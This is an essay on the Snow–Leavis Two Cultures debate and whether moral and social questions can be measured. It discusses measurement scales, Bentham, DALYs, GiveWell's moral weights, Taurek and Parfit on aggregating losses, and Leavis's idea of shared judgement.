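# The Two Cultures debate and whether moral and social questions can be measured

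## Snow's 1959 lecture and what it means to measure something

The Two Cultures debate is a quarrel about the standing of science and literature in modern society, and about what counts as a better life. It began on 7 May 1959, when the English novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow gave the Rede Lecture, an annual public lecture at the University of Cambridge. He argued that scientists and literary intellectuals had become strangers to each other, and that the world's poor would suffer as a result. The literary critic F. R. Leavis attacked him in 1962, and the argument continued intermittently until 1970. People still use "the two cultures" to describe the gap between the sciences and the humanities. The dispute about education also involved a harder one about how far we can use figures for income, health or length of life to judge whether people live well, and what governments ought to do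 about it. Philosophers, economists and social scientists have since taken this second dispute much further.

Snow (1905–1980) belonged to both groups. In *C.P. Snow — The Two Cultures*, Combrink (1981) writes that he came from a lower-middle-class family in Leicester, took a first-class degree in chemistry, and went on to a Cambridge doctorate and a college fellowship. During the war he recruited scientists for the government. He wrote novels throughout this time.

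Before his Cambridge lecture, Snow (1956) published an early version of the idea in *The Two Cultures*, an essay for the weekly *New Statesman*. The essay already treats ignorance of the second law of thermodynamics as a gap in a person's education. It also claims that the best thing scientists could give everyone else was moral, namely their refusal to conclude that society must be tragic because each individual life is. It doesn't discuss industrialisation or poor countries, which Snow added in 1959, changing what the argument was about.

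The general topic was much older than Snow's lecture. The biologist T. H. Huxley argued in Birmingham in 1880 that a scientific education could cultivate a person as well as a literary one could. The poet and critic Matthew Arnold replied in 1882, in his own Rede Lecture, that people still needed literature to connect scientific findings with their sense of conduct and of beauty. The historian Guy Ortolano, talking to Haiyan Yang in *Two Cultures and Beyond* (2009), warns against treating the Victorian exchange and the one in the 1960s as a single argument. He thinks each belonged to its own time, though memories of the earlier exchange shaped how people understood the later one.

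### The four parts of the lecture

*The Two Cultures* (Snow, 1959) begins by describing two groups, scientists and literary intellectuals, who were similar in intelligence and pay but did not understand each other and had almost stopped talking. Snow had some evidence about the scientists from interviews. During and after the war, he and his colleagues had interviewed thirty to forty thousand scientists and engineers, about a quarter of those in the country. Most of them read few books, and they regarded Dickens as a forbiddingly difficult author. His evidence about literary people came from parties. When guests complained about how illiterate scientists were, he asked how many of them could describe the second law of thermodynamics, the principle that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Nobody could. Snow thought this was roughly like asking whether they had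 read a work of Shakespeare's. He guessed that nine in ten would have been lost if he had asked what mass or acceleration meant, which he considered the equivalent of asking "Can you read?"

Snow's evidence is thin. In *'Two cultures' turns 50*, Crease (2009) says that Snow's idea of culture is vague, that his proof is anecdotal, and that he stereotypes both groups. Crease still thinks the anecdote was brilliant, because it exposed literary people's habit of mistaking their own culture for the whole of culture.

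Snow's moral argument also begins in this part. He told his audience that nothing can be done about the fact that each of us dies alone, but that most people in the world were also underfed and died before their time, which could be changed. He thought literary intellectuals were prone to brood on the loneliness of death and let other people go without a meal. A scientist had once put it to him that Yeats, Pound and Wyndham Lewis were politically wicked and had helped to bring Auschwitz nearer. Snow declined to defend them, though he thought it unfair to judge all writers by the years 1914 to 1930. Combrink quotes the American critic Lionel Trilling, who took the lecture to be an indictment of literature on social and moral grounds. These pages of the lecture strongly support his reading.

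The next part calls intellectuals "natural Luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Snow said that Ruskin, Morris, Thoreau, Emerson and Lawrence responded to industry with little more than "screams of horror". The only world-class writer he could think of who had understood it was Ibsen in old age. He contrasted these writers with his own grandfather, who left school at ten and rose no higher than maintenance foreman in a tramway depot, yet felt he had done a lot compared with *his* grandfather, who was probably a farm labourer and could not read. "Industrialisation is the only hope of the poor", Snow declared, and part of his proof was that wherever poor people had the chance, they left the land for the factories as fast as the factories could take them. He argued that a man may choose to live like Thoreau at Walden Pond, and lose most of his children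 in infancy and twenty years of his own life, but may not make that choice for people who are not free to choose. Snow called health, food and education the "primary gains" of industry. He also mentioned losses, including that a society organised for industry is easy to organise for all-out war.

Snow distinguished the industrial revolution, the long move from farms to factories, from a newer "scientific revolution" of electronics, atomic energy and automation. He thought England was training far too few people for the newer one. By his figures, the United States trained one and a half times as many scientists and engineers per head as England, and the Soviet Union two and a half times as many. English schools made children specialise early and pushed a small elite very hard. He wanted many more people to have a sound technical education, and he wanted politicians and administrators who could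 at least follow what scientists were telling them. He also criticised pure scientists for looking down on engineering as work for second-rate minds, and admitted that he had done so himself thirty years before.

Snow's argument led up to the gap between rich and poor countries. Life expectancy in India was less than half that in England. Snow believed that people anywhere can learn technology with predictable results, that Asia, Africa and Latin America could industrialise within fifty years, and that the gap would be gone, one way or another, by the year 2000. The job needed capital, teachers and engineers. India alone would need ten to twenty thousand engineers from Britain and America, and nobody had them to send. The quarrel between the cultures mattered to him because the traditional culture still ran the West and could not grasp how big or how fast the change had to be. He had almost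 nothing to offer on the politics and admitted it, saying the best one could do was "nag away". Christ's College, where he had been a fellow, makes the same point less kindly in its notice of a later lecture in his name, saying that he simply assumed the benefits of knowledge would flow to the places that lacked them.

### The reception and the "Second Look"

Snow's lecture drew little response at first. In *The Two Cultures: A Second Look*, Snow (1963) recalls some editorials, few reviews and a number of interesting private letters. The magazine *Encounter* printed long extracts. Then the discussion grew until he felt "uncomfortably like the sorcerer's apprentice" (quoted in Jardine, 2012, *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*). The real uproar came with Leavis, who denied that a rising standard of living shows that people live well.

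Scientists and writers took both sides in the dispute between Snow and Leavis. Ortolano and Yang point out that the *Times Literary Supplement* championed Snow's argument while the scientific journal *Nature* carried challenges to it. The scientists Michael Polanyi and Michael Yudkin supported Leavis, and the writers William Gerhardi and Edith Sitwell opposed him. Ortolano's explanation is political. Both men wanted a society that would find and train talent, but Snow thought modern Britain was already good at letting talent rise, while Leavis thought it was destroying the capacity for excellence. Jardine complains instead that a warning about how an advanced democracy governs itself shrank into a squabble between university departments. Either account fits the lecture better than a war between the arts and the sciences does, though Snow's choice of title is partly to blame for that reading.

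In the "Second Look", published in October 1963, Snow wrote that he had thought of calling the lecture "The Rich and the Poor" and rather wished he had not changed his mind. 2020 Science's *50 years on, have we missed the point of C.P. Snow's "Two-cultures?"* (2009) quotes this and argues that the famous phrase obscured what Snow cared about. Snow's own account supports this. He had two aims, to reform education and to sharpen rich societies' concern for those less lucky, and he wrote that the second was "always the more pressing" in his mind.

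In the "Second Look", Snow also conceded that a third culture might be forming. Some of his friends, including historians and sociologists, had objected even before the lecture that they belonged in neither camp, but he had kept to two cultures for the sake of a clear contrast. *Shift in culture*, an essay on what became of Snow's idea, quotes his description of the third culture, which would include social history, sociology, demography, economics, medicine and several other fields, all concerned with how people live or have lived, "not in terms of legend, but of fact". In *Cults not Cultures*, the journalist Henry Fairlie scathingly calls the list a hotch-potch that only an ideology could hold together. He has a point, since architecture, which is also on the list, shares very little method with demography. But most of the fields Snow named do count things about people, such as what they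 earn and eat, how long they live and what they die of, so an argument about measuring human life was bound to start there.

### How measurement enters the argument

Snow never asked whether ethics can be measured, but his argument raises the question because it rests on claims about illness and life expectancy. In the 1963 version, as 2020 Science quotes it, he argues roughly that perhaps two-thirds of humanity live close to illness and early death, with half the life expectancy of people in rich countries. Applied science can remove this suffering, he says, so the rich have no excuse for leaving it alone. He states the values behind the argument in one sentence: it is better that people should live than die, that they should not go hungry, and that they should not have to watch their children die.

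Hardly anyone will reject those values, but the conclusion also depends on two further assumptions: that food supply and length of life show which of two societies is doing better, and that they outweigh whatever industry takes away. Snow acknowledged the losses industry brings in a note to the lecture, comparing them to those of the ancient change from hunting to farming, which for some people "must have been a genuine spiritual impoverishment". He gave no method for weighing such a loss against twenty extra years of life. He granted that people have more than material needs, but held that this released nobody from the duty to meet the material ones.

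To measure is to assign numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. For example, a longer rod gets a larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their individual numbers. People make mistakes when they assume that a relation that holds only among the numbers also holds among the things.

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of measurement. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales into four types by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information.

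| Scale | Everyday example | Changes that lose nothing | A statement that survives them | A statement that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any swap, so long as no two players share a number | These are two different players | Number 10 is twice number 5 |
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Any renumbering that keeps the order | She finished ahead of him | The gap between first and second equals the gap between second and third |
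| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | The rise from 10° to 20° equals the rise from 20° to 30° | 20° is twice as hot as 10° |
| Ratio | Weight in kilograms | Multiplying by a positive constant | This sack is twice as heavy as that one | This sack weighs 10, with no unit given |

Temperature shows how the test works. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, so 10°C becomes 50°F and 20°C becomes 68°F, which is not twice 50. The second temperature seemed twice as hot only because of where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Equal steps stay equal after the conversion, since 10, 20 and 30 become 50, 68 and 86, which are 18 apart. In general, if each reading *x* becomes *ax* + *b*, the *b* cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, but not when one is divided by another. The Kelvin scale starts from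 a true zero, so ratios on it are meaningful. On that scale, 20°C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than 10°C.

Ordinal scales cause more trouble in social questions, because people tend to average them. Suppose three people in each of two towns rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The answers are 3, 3 and 3 in the first town, and 1, 2 and 5 in the second. The averages are 3 and about 2.7, so the first town agrees more on average. But if the numbers show only the order of the answers, the top answer could just as well be labeled 10 instead of 5. That would raise the second town's average to about 4.3, above the first town's, though nobody has changed their mind. The medians would still be 3 and 2.

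Stevens drew a rule from cases like this. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarizes it as using only those statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another. Stevens did not insist on the rule, noting that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with fruitful results, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing the practice. Some statisticians dislike the scheme itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to its use in guiding the design of statistical software and say that it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. Their dispute with Stevens is about which calculations are worth running. The claim that one town agrees more than the other is still unsupported if it depends on writing 5 instead of 10.

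### Three questions inside "is it measurable?"

People who argue over whether health, happiness or justice can be measured are often answering different questions: whether the thing comes in amounts, whether we can find out those amounts, and whether we should base decisions on them. Answering yes to one of these questions does not imply answering yes to the others.

Years of life are plainly a quantity. Other cases are less clear, and history gives us reason to be cautious about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Aristotle classed justice, health and hotness as qualities, which can be greater or less but never equal in the way two lengths can. Hotness is now measured on the Kelvin scale, but to establish that justice can be measured too, someone would have to show that one difference in justice can equal another, or at least that just and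 unjust arrangements fall into a single order.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee on whether sensation can be measured. Stevens reports that its 19 members were about as divided when they finished in 1940 as when they started. One of them held that a numerical law of sensation means nothing until somebody explains what it is to add one sensation to another. Stevens answered that adding is not required. Listeners in his field could judge the ratio of one loudness to another, and he thought that was enough for a ratio scale. He also proposed to call any consistent rule for assigning numerals a kind of measurement. Numbering football shirts then counts as measurement, and the definition leaves open which relations among the numbers correspond to relations in the world.

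Finding out the amounts is a separate problem. There was an exact number of people alive on any given day in the year 1000, but no one will ever know it. Snow faced a more ordinary version of this problem when he reported some evidence that Indians and other Asians were eating less than they had a generation earlier. He added that informants at the Food and Agriculture Organization, the United Nations agency, had warned him not to put much trust in the statistics. Better surveys can fix that kind of ignorance, but they can't help measure something that has no amounts.

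Even perfectly accurate figures would not settle whether to base a decision on them. Snow had an example in Cambridge's old Mathematical Tripos. The examination's defenders thought its ranking uniquely objective, but its best young mathematicians thought it worthless. A minister who does use a figure such as life expectancy may treat it as one consideration among several or rank policies by it alone. Snow wanted something in between, in which hunger and early death set the direction and no formula decided the rest. Leavis could have accepted every number in the lecture and still refused to judge a society by them.

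## The case for counting lives and suffering

The argument for counting starts from the contrast Snow drew between the loneliness of death, which nobody can cure, and hunger and early death, which people can do something about. There is never enough money or skill to help everyone at once, so somebody has to choose whom to help. People who would choose by counting reason that one person's pain matters as much as anyone else's equal pain, so between two policies that cost the same, they would pick the one that relieves more pain.

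### Bentham's sum

This reasoning is 170 years older than Snow's lecture. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, the English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham (1789) told lawmakers that pleasures and pains are the instruments they work with, so they should understand their value. He listed seven things that decide it. A pleasure or pain counts for more if it is more intense, lasts longer, is more certain to come, or will come sooner. It also matters whether it will lead to more feelings of the same kind (fecundity) and whether it will stay free of feelings of the opposite kind (purity). The last is the number of people affected, which he called extent.

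Bentham proposed that a legislator judge a law by taking one affected person, adding up the pleasures the law would bring that person, now and later, and subtracting the pains. The legislator would then do the same for everyone else affected and add the balances together. Bentham wanted people to keep this procedure in mind, though he did not expect them to carry it out before every vote or verdict. He thought their decisions would become more exact the closer they came to it.

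Some of Bentham's seven dimensions of pleasure and pain are easy to put into numbers. Duration has a unit and a true zero, and extent is the number of people affected. Intensity has no unit, but the legislator needs one to work out how many minutes of mild pain equal a minute of severe pain. Bentham's own example avoids this problem. He said people already use his method when they value land by how long they will hold it and how surely and how soon they will get it. But he admitted that they never think about how intense the pleasures will be, since that depends on what each owner does with the land. Comparing one person's intensity with another's is harder still, and economists later disagreed about whether anyone can do it.

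### Years of healthy life

Health economists made up for the missing unit by asking people what trades they would accept. If someone with a chronic illness expects to live ten more years but would accept eight in full health, a year with her illness is worth 0.8 of a healthy year. A treatment that gives her ten extra years in that state yields eight quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). The disability-adjusted life-year (DALY) instead counts healthy years lost, using disability weights that run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, gives the example of a condition that kills people five years early and leaves them deaf for their last ten years. With a weight of 0.333 for deafness, the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs.

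The weights come from surveys. In the 1990s, panels of health professionals judged how many people cured of one condition were worth as much as a given number of lives saved. The Global Burden of Disease study, the international project that produces most of the DALY figures in use, changed the method for its 2010 round. It gave about 30,000 people, including households in Bangladesh, Peru and Tanzania, short descriptions of two imaginary patients and asked which was healthier. The researchers placed two conditions far apart if nearly everyone picked the same patient, and close together if the answers split evenly. They converted the results to the scale from 0 to 1 using further questions that compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness.

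The weights depend heavily on how the conditions are described. The 2010 round gave complete deafness a weight of 0.033, a tenth of Ord's figure. After the researchers rewrote the description, the 2013 round gave it 0.215, more than six times as high. Disability campaigners raise a more fundamental objection: if a year with a disability counts for less than a healthy year, saving a disabled person's life earns a lower score than saving someone else's.

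Suppose a donor has $10,000. *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, a 2025 article by GiveWell, an American organisation that researches where donations do most good, very roughly estimates that this sum could prevent two children from dying of malaria or correct clubfoot, a painful deformity present from birth, in eight children. If each child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, that programme averts 2 × 60 = 120 DALYs. For clubfoot in both feet, GiveWell (2025) uses a weight of 0.237. If the benefit lasts 50 years, treating eight children averts 8 × 0.237 × 50, or about 95 DALYs. The malaria programme averts more DALYs, but if the clubfoot benefit lasted 65 years, the clubfoot programme would avert slightly more.

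### How much is at stake

Ord thinks close contests like this are unusual, and he argues for counting because the options normally differ so widely. He imagines a budget of $40,000 for fighting blindness. It could train one guide dog and its blind owner in the United States, or it could pay for surgery against trachoma, an eye infection common in parts of Africa, at less than $20 per patient cured. The same money could therefore help one person or more than 2,000. The gap is enormous even though Ord overstates what the surgery does. It prevents blindness by stopping eyelashes from scraping the eye, but it cannot restore lost sight, and some patients would not have gone blind without it.

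Ord also cites a 2006 compendium of 108 health interventions in developing countries. The least cost-effective, treatment for an AIDS-related cancer called Kaposi's sarcoma, averted 0.02 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per $1,000. The median was 5 and the best was 300, which is 15,000 times the worst and 60 times the median. Within HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups did about 1,400 times as much good per dollar as treating the cancer. Ord concludes that spending a health budget without considering cost-effectiveness can easily lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done, and that people die as a result.

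Ord uses the same spread to answer doubts about the weights. Different reasonable choices might change a DALY figure by a factor of two, he says, which hardly matters when the options differ by a factor of a hundred. The history of the deafness weight shows that two is too low. Ord also allows for error in the estimates themselves. If the best interventions were ten times worse than they looked and the worst ten times better, a factor of 150 would remain. That allowance may also be too small. Chance overestimates tend to end up at the top of any ranking of rough estimates, and in 2011 GiveWell found that mistakes in the compendium's calculation for deworming, one of its best performers, had made deworming look about a hundred times better than it was.

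The eradication of smallpox is better evidence because it is a result, not a forecast. By Ord's figures, it cost about $1.5 billion and has saved more than 100 million lives, at less than $15 each. Few other uses of public money save lives for anything close to that price, so very large differences do exist, even if 15,000 is an exaggeration.

Ord also answers people who think that rights or virtue matter as well as results. He argues that every plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, and that a funder who picks the better of two health programmes violates nobody's rights. He grants that fairness counts too, such as when a programme reaches a relatively affluent city and neglects a poorer countryside, but he doubts that such concerns could ever cancel out 99 per cent of the benefit. Because he measures benefits in healthy years rather than money, rich patients count for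 no more than poor ones.

### GiveWell's exchange rates

GiveWell does not rely on DALYs alone, because they leave out income. Given as cash, the same $10,000 would double the consumption of about fifteen very poor people for a year, a gain that DALYs don't measure. To compare cash with medicine, GiveWell assigns "moral weights" to outcomes. Doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1, averting a year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3, and averting a death is worth between 12 and 134, depending on age. By these weights, the cash scores 15, the eight clubfoot treatments 240, and the two lives saved from malaria 254.

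GiveWell's staff used to set the moral weights themselves. In 2019 GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people who resembled the recipients. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes interviews with about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers asked how much respondents would pay for a medicine that reduced deaths from an imaginary disease from 20 to 15 in every 1,000 people over ten years. They also asked respondents to choose between two programmes for the community, one that saved more lives and one that gave cash to more families, and raised the number of families step by step.

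| Where the weight came from | Death of a child under 5 | Death of an older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Survey, choice between programmes | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell after the survey | 100 | 100 |
| GiveWell, July 2025 | 84 (newborn) to 127 (ages one to four) | 86 (aged forty) |

The respondents valued life, especially young children's lives, much more highly than the staff had. But 38 per cent would not give up one child's life even for the maximum of $10 million in cash, and some said that life is sacred and cannot be compared with money. The average therefore depends almost entirely on how the analyst treats these people's answers. Many respondents also had trouble understanding risk. Only about a third could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 is the larger risk. In pilot interviews, people would pay only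 about twice as much for the imaginary vaccine when it was made thirty times as effective.

GiveWell therefore took the survey as one input among several. It settled on 100 for a death at any age, then asked about 70 of its largest donors how deaths at different ages compare, and used their answers to draw the curve by age. It says the result is unsatisfactory and lacks a clear rationale. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the survey with moving money towards health charities, but GiveWell wrote at the time that it had no major effect on the 2019 allocation.

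In 2025 IDinsight made a second attempt, testing improved methods in Kenya and India, but the results did not settle the matter. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of the Kenyan sample still refused to trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers. When the choice was between cash and a young woman's access to contraception, nearly everyone refused. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, which explains the grant for this work, GiveWell had estimated only a 15 per cent chance that a full new survey would shift its ratio for young children by more than half.

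GiveWell has since begun to use two exchange rates between lives and income. In September 2025 it announced that it would look for programmes that raise incomes, with up to $10 million to spend in the first year, and would judge them as if saving a life were worth about 50 doublings of income instead of the usual 100. It did this because some donors, staff and recipients value income more than its standard weights imply. Its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says in the 2026 GiveWell podcast *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* that such trade-offs are philosophical questions and that he doesn't think GiveWell is especially well placed to find the truth about them. The weights make GiveWell's choices consistent and visible to outsiders, but they are decisions, and nobody has measured how many doublings of income a life is worth.

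### Whether feeling can do the counting

Defenders of counting argue against relying on sympathy instead, because it varies little with scale. Their favourite evidence is an American survey from the early 1990s about migrating birds that drown in ponds of waste oil. Economists asked people how much their households would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, for nets to cover the ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

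The result is striking, but the questionnaire helped to produce it. It also gave the birds at risk as a share of the region's 8.5 million, in the words "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". People who went by the percentages had little reason to give different answers. The economist Richard Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, cites more than thirty tests in which separate groups were asked about different amounts of a good, and finds that in most of them people would pay more for a larger amount. It is also not obvious that they should pay in strict proportion. A reader of *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay on these results by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, objected that birds breed until they fill the available habitat, so saving a hundred times as many need not leave a hundred times as many alive later. Households also have limited budgets.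 Still, it seems clear that willingness to pay usually rises much more slowly than the numbers do, as it did with the vaccine in GiveWell's pilots.

A second line of evidence compares donations for one victim with donations for many. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then gave them a letter asking for a donation. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. In a related experiment, people who were first told that donors favour identified victims gave less to Rokia and no more to the millions. So even if the effect is real, teaching people about it may only reduce what they give.

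The tendency to give more when a victim is identified may not be real. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 and found no effect. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, lists theirs as the only repeat and as a failure. The choice of appeal explained almost none of the variation in what people offered, at most about 0.3 per cent. The donations were hypothetical this time, which might account for the difference, but other research also suggests little or no effect. A pooled analysis of 41 results had found only a weak correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and getting more help. Maier and his colleagues corrected those results for the tendency of journals to print positive findings and got 0.002. Another team, with 1,835 participants, found that people offered no more for one sick child than for eight, whether or not they saw names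 and pictures.

The case for counting should therefore not rely on the Rokia study. But the failed replications do little to weaken the case, because if people offer the same amount for one girl as for millions, they are still not responding to the number.

### Whether losses to different people add up

None of this shows that the number ought to matter. The American philosopher John Taurek denied that it should in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Most people would give it to the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of living.

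Taurek thought that a death is bad because of what the person who dies loses. In this case nobody would lose more than one life, and nobody would experience all five losses. He said the same about pain, arguing that however many people have a slight headache, their headaches do not add up to anybody's migraine. He also thought that if the person who needs all of the drug owns it, the owner may keep it and live. It would be hard to see what gave the owner that right if five deaths were a worse outcome than one, whoever was choosing.

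The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He argued that the owner may keep his drug because people may give their own survival extra weight, a reason that doesn't apply to a stranger with the drug to give away. He also rejected the idea that saving the five slights the one: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Suffering can also add up, he argued, without becoming a single, more intense pain. A woman facing fifty headaches over her lifetime might reasonably choose one migraine instead, even though the headaches would never combine into a migraine.

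Parfit deals with the drug's owner convincingly. He is less convincing about the headaches, because one woman bears all fifty of them, and Taurek's objection was that no single person bears all the pain when it is spread across fifty people. Adding up harms also raises the question of where to stop. If a mild complaint has a disability weight of 0.01, sparing 2.2 million people one day of it averts as many DALYs as saving a child with 60 years to live, but very few people would let the child die to do that.

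Some philosophers have tried to defend saving the greater number without adding anything up. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version in the 1990s. Suppose we can save either Ann, or Beth and Carol. If only Ann and Beth were in danger, it would be a tie, and a coin toss would be fair. But Carol has just as much to lose, and if we still toss the coin, she can complain that her life made no difference to our decision. So Carol breaks the tie, and we should save her and Beth.

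Michael Otsuka objected that Carol tips the balance only because Beth is already on her side, which looks like adding the two women's claims together. One could also take account of Carol by drawing lots among all three women, which would give Ann one chance in three. But the tie-breaking argument shows that someone can doubt Taurek's coin toss without believing that different people's losses can be added up. The argument works when everybody has about the same at stake, as in Ord's choice between helping one blind person and helping 2,000. It can't decide between saving two children's lives and saving eight children's feet. Using DALYs or moral weights for that comparison requires the stronger claim that Parfit defended.

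Taurek himself allowed an exception that covers much of public policy. He thought that if the people of an island have jointly paid for a rescue boat, its captain may be obliged to go where he can save the most people, because each islander, not knowing where he would be when disaster struck, had reason to agree to that rule in advance. A national health service is much like the boat. A charity that spends American donations in Kenya is less like it, since its patients have not paid for it or agreed to anything, though the same rule would still give most of them a better chance of being saved.

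## Leavis's case that living standards do not show how well people live

Anyone who counts must first decide what is worth counting. Bentham chose pleasure, health economists chose healthy years, and GiveWell added income. F. R. Leavis (1895–1978) thought Snow had made such a choice without noticing it. Leavis taught English at Downing College, Cambridge, and had edited the critical journal *Scrutiny* for two decades. He did not dispute Snow's figures on hunger and early death, but he denied that people in a society live well just because its figures are better.

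Leavis made the argument on 28 February 1962, in his college's annual Richmond Lecture, along with insults aimed at Snow. He called Snow "intellectually as undistinguished as it is possible to be" and said that Snow did not exist as a novelist. *Revisiting the Two Cultures Debate Sixty Years On* (Brown, 2026) quotes the novelist Howard Jacobson, then one of Leavis's students. Jacobson remembers a quiet, sombre speaker, and university dignitaries gathering up their robes and walking out while the students counted them. The weekly *Spectator* printed the text on 9 March. *"The two cultures" today* (Kimball, 1994) reports that more than thirty angry letters followed, most of them on Snow's side.

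Leavis's insults had a purpose. Schoolchildren were discussing Snow's lecture in their Cambridge entrance essays, and Leavis thought that a country that regarded Snow as a sage could no longer tell good thinking from bad. But Snow could be a poor novelist and still be right about India, so the insults do not support Leavis's argument about living standards.

### Hoping for other people

Snow granted that each of us dies alone, but he still had a social hope, which he called "jam tomorrow". Leavis asked where this hope could be found if not in individuals. Individuals, not societies, eat, grieve and die, and whatever a new factory does, it does for particular people, each of whom will still die alone. Leavis said Snow was hoping on other people's behalf for a kind of happiness that Snow would have had no illusions about if someone had offered it to him.

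Snow seemed to believe both that material comfort is the test of how well people live and that food comes first for hungry people. Leavis's question counts against the belief about comfort but not the one about food, which Snow cared about most. A drowning man needs air before anything else, but nobody concludes that breathing is the measure of a life. In the same way, food can come first for hungry people without being the test of how well they live once they have it.

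Leavis thought many people besides Snow applied this test. In a passage quoted in Popula's *the one culture* (2018), he described a world where people take the standard of living as "an ultimate criterion" and aim above all to raise it. They think about wages, what wages will buy and the technology that makes leisure worth having, and they believe productivity must keep rising no matter what. He contrasted this view with that of the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who he said could not have conceived of well-being as a "merely material" matter, a remark quoted in *The Spectator*'s leader of 30 March 1962. He offered America as a warning, citing its energy, high standard of living and "human emptiness", by which he meant boredom and a craving for alcohol, among other things.

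He also asked whether anyone would claim that ordinary people in modern societies have more humanity or more life in them than Bushmen or Indian peasants do. A hostile letter in The Spectator (1962) compared this question to a bottle top shining dimly in a dustbin. It is the weakest point in the lecture. Leavis gave no evidence about how Bushmen or peasants live, and Snow's complaint was that more of the peasant's children die. If drink shows that Americans live badly, someone needs to measure whether they drink more than other people. Leavis's admirers have the same problem. In *The Richmond Lecture*, a 1972 defence of Leavis, Tasker blames technological change for crime, drug addiction and neurosis, all of which people count, but he relies on what he saw while teaching abroad.

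Leavis went furthest when he wrote, in a passage quoted in a *Prospect* review, that "individual lives cannot be aggregated or equated" or treated as quantities in any way. Taken literally, his view matches that of Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five. Leavis more likely meant that what makes a life worth living cannot be added up across people. On that reading, we can still count the children who survive, and we are mistaken only if we infer from the total how they lived.

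### What Leavis granted

Leavis accepted more of Snow's programme than his tone suggests. He expected technology to keep advancing and did not propose to resist it, and he agreed that better scientific education would be a good thing. But he complained that concern with such matters was "disastrously not enough". Brown is too harsh in saying that Leavis conceded none of Snow's valuable points, though a reader could easily miss the concessions among the insults. When his lecture came out as a book in October 1962, Leavis published it alongside an essay by Michael Yudkin, a biochemist who also disagreed with Snow.

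On Kimball's account, Leavis refused to accept that science is a moral resource. People can use science to work out how to get what they want, but they have to decide for themselves what to want. Snow, however, thought there was a moral component "right in the grain of science itself", and that scientists were on the whole better disposed towards the poor than writers were. Brown answers that chemists, engineers and doctors helped to run Auschwitz, which Snow's scientist friend had linked to the poets.

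Still, Leavis said almost nothing about how hungry countries should get food and medicine, or which kinds of industry they should reject. Snow's plans were vague, but he did call for engineers.

### The third realm

Leavis thought living standards do not show how well people live, and in their place he described a kind of judgement rather than a better index. He explained this judgement by asking where a poem is. A poem exists only when readers re-create it in their own minds, so it isn't the ink on the page, which a person who knows no English can see while missing the poem. But it isn't a private feeling either, because readers can meet in it, argue about it and persuade one another. Leavis called this the "third realm", meaning whatever is neither merely personal nor public in the way a laboratory object is.

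People find out what is in this realm by talking. One reader says, in effect, "This is so, isn't it?", and another replies "Yes, but—" and adds a correction, which sends the first reader back to the poem. If enough people do this for long enough, the poem becomes something they hold in common and can be wrong about. Leavis later applied the same account to language in general. He wrote that words mean something because individuals have meant something by them, but that "there is no meaning unless individual beings can meet in it" (quoted by Joyce, in *Meeting in Meaning*). The words people use to judge a life, such as "wasted" or "generous", presumably get their meaning this way too.

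One person can measure a thing and hand the result to another. A minister in Delhi can use the life expectancy of a village he has never seen, without caring about anybody in it. But on Leavis's view he could not use a friend's verdict that the village is a good place to live, because a judgement is personal or it is nothing, and nobody can take over someone else's. He would have to go there, or read something good enough to make him see it, and then judge for himself. Governments prefer numbers because officials can use them without doing this, but they may lose that personal judgement as a result.

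Leavis thought rapid technical change made such judgement more necessary. He foresaw "tests and challenges so unprecedented" that mankind would need to be in "full intelligent possession of its full humanity". On his reasoning, a statistic measures progress towards an aim somebody has already chosen, while new powers keep raising the question of what to aim at. He wanted universities to keep the necessary intelligence alive, with a strong English school at the centre. Brown's point that Snow ignored the environment altogether seems to support him, since Snow's index could have kept rising despite serious environmental damage. But scientists noticed part of that damage by measuring carbon dioxide, and they could not have learned of it by reading Lawrence.

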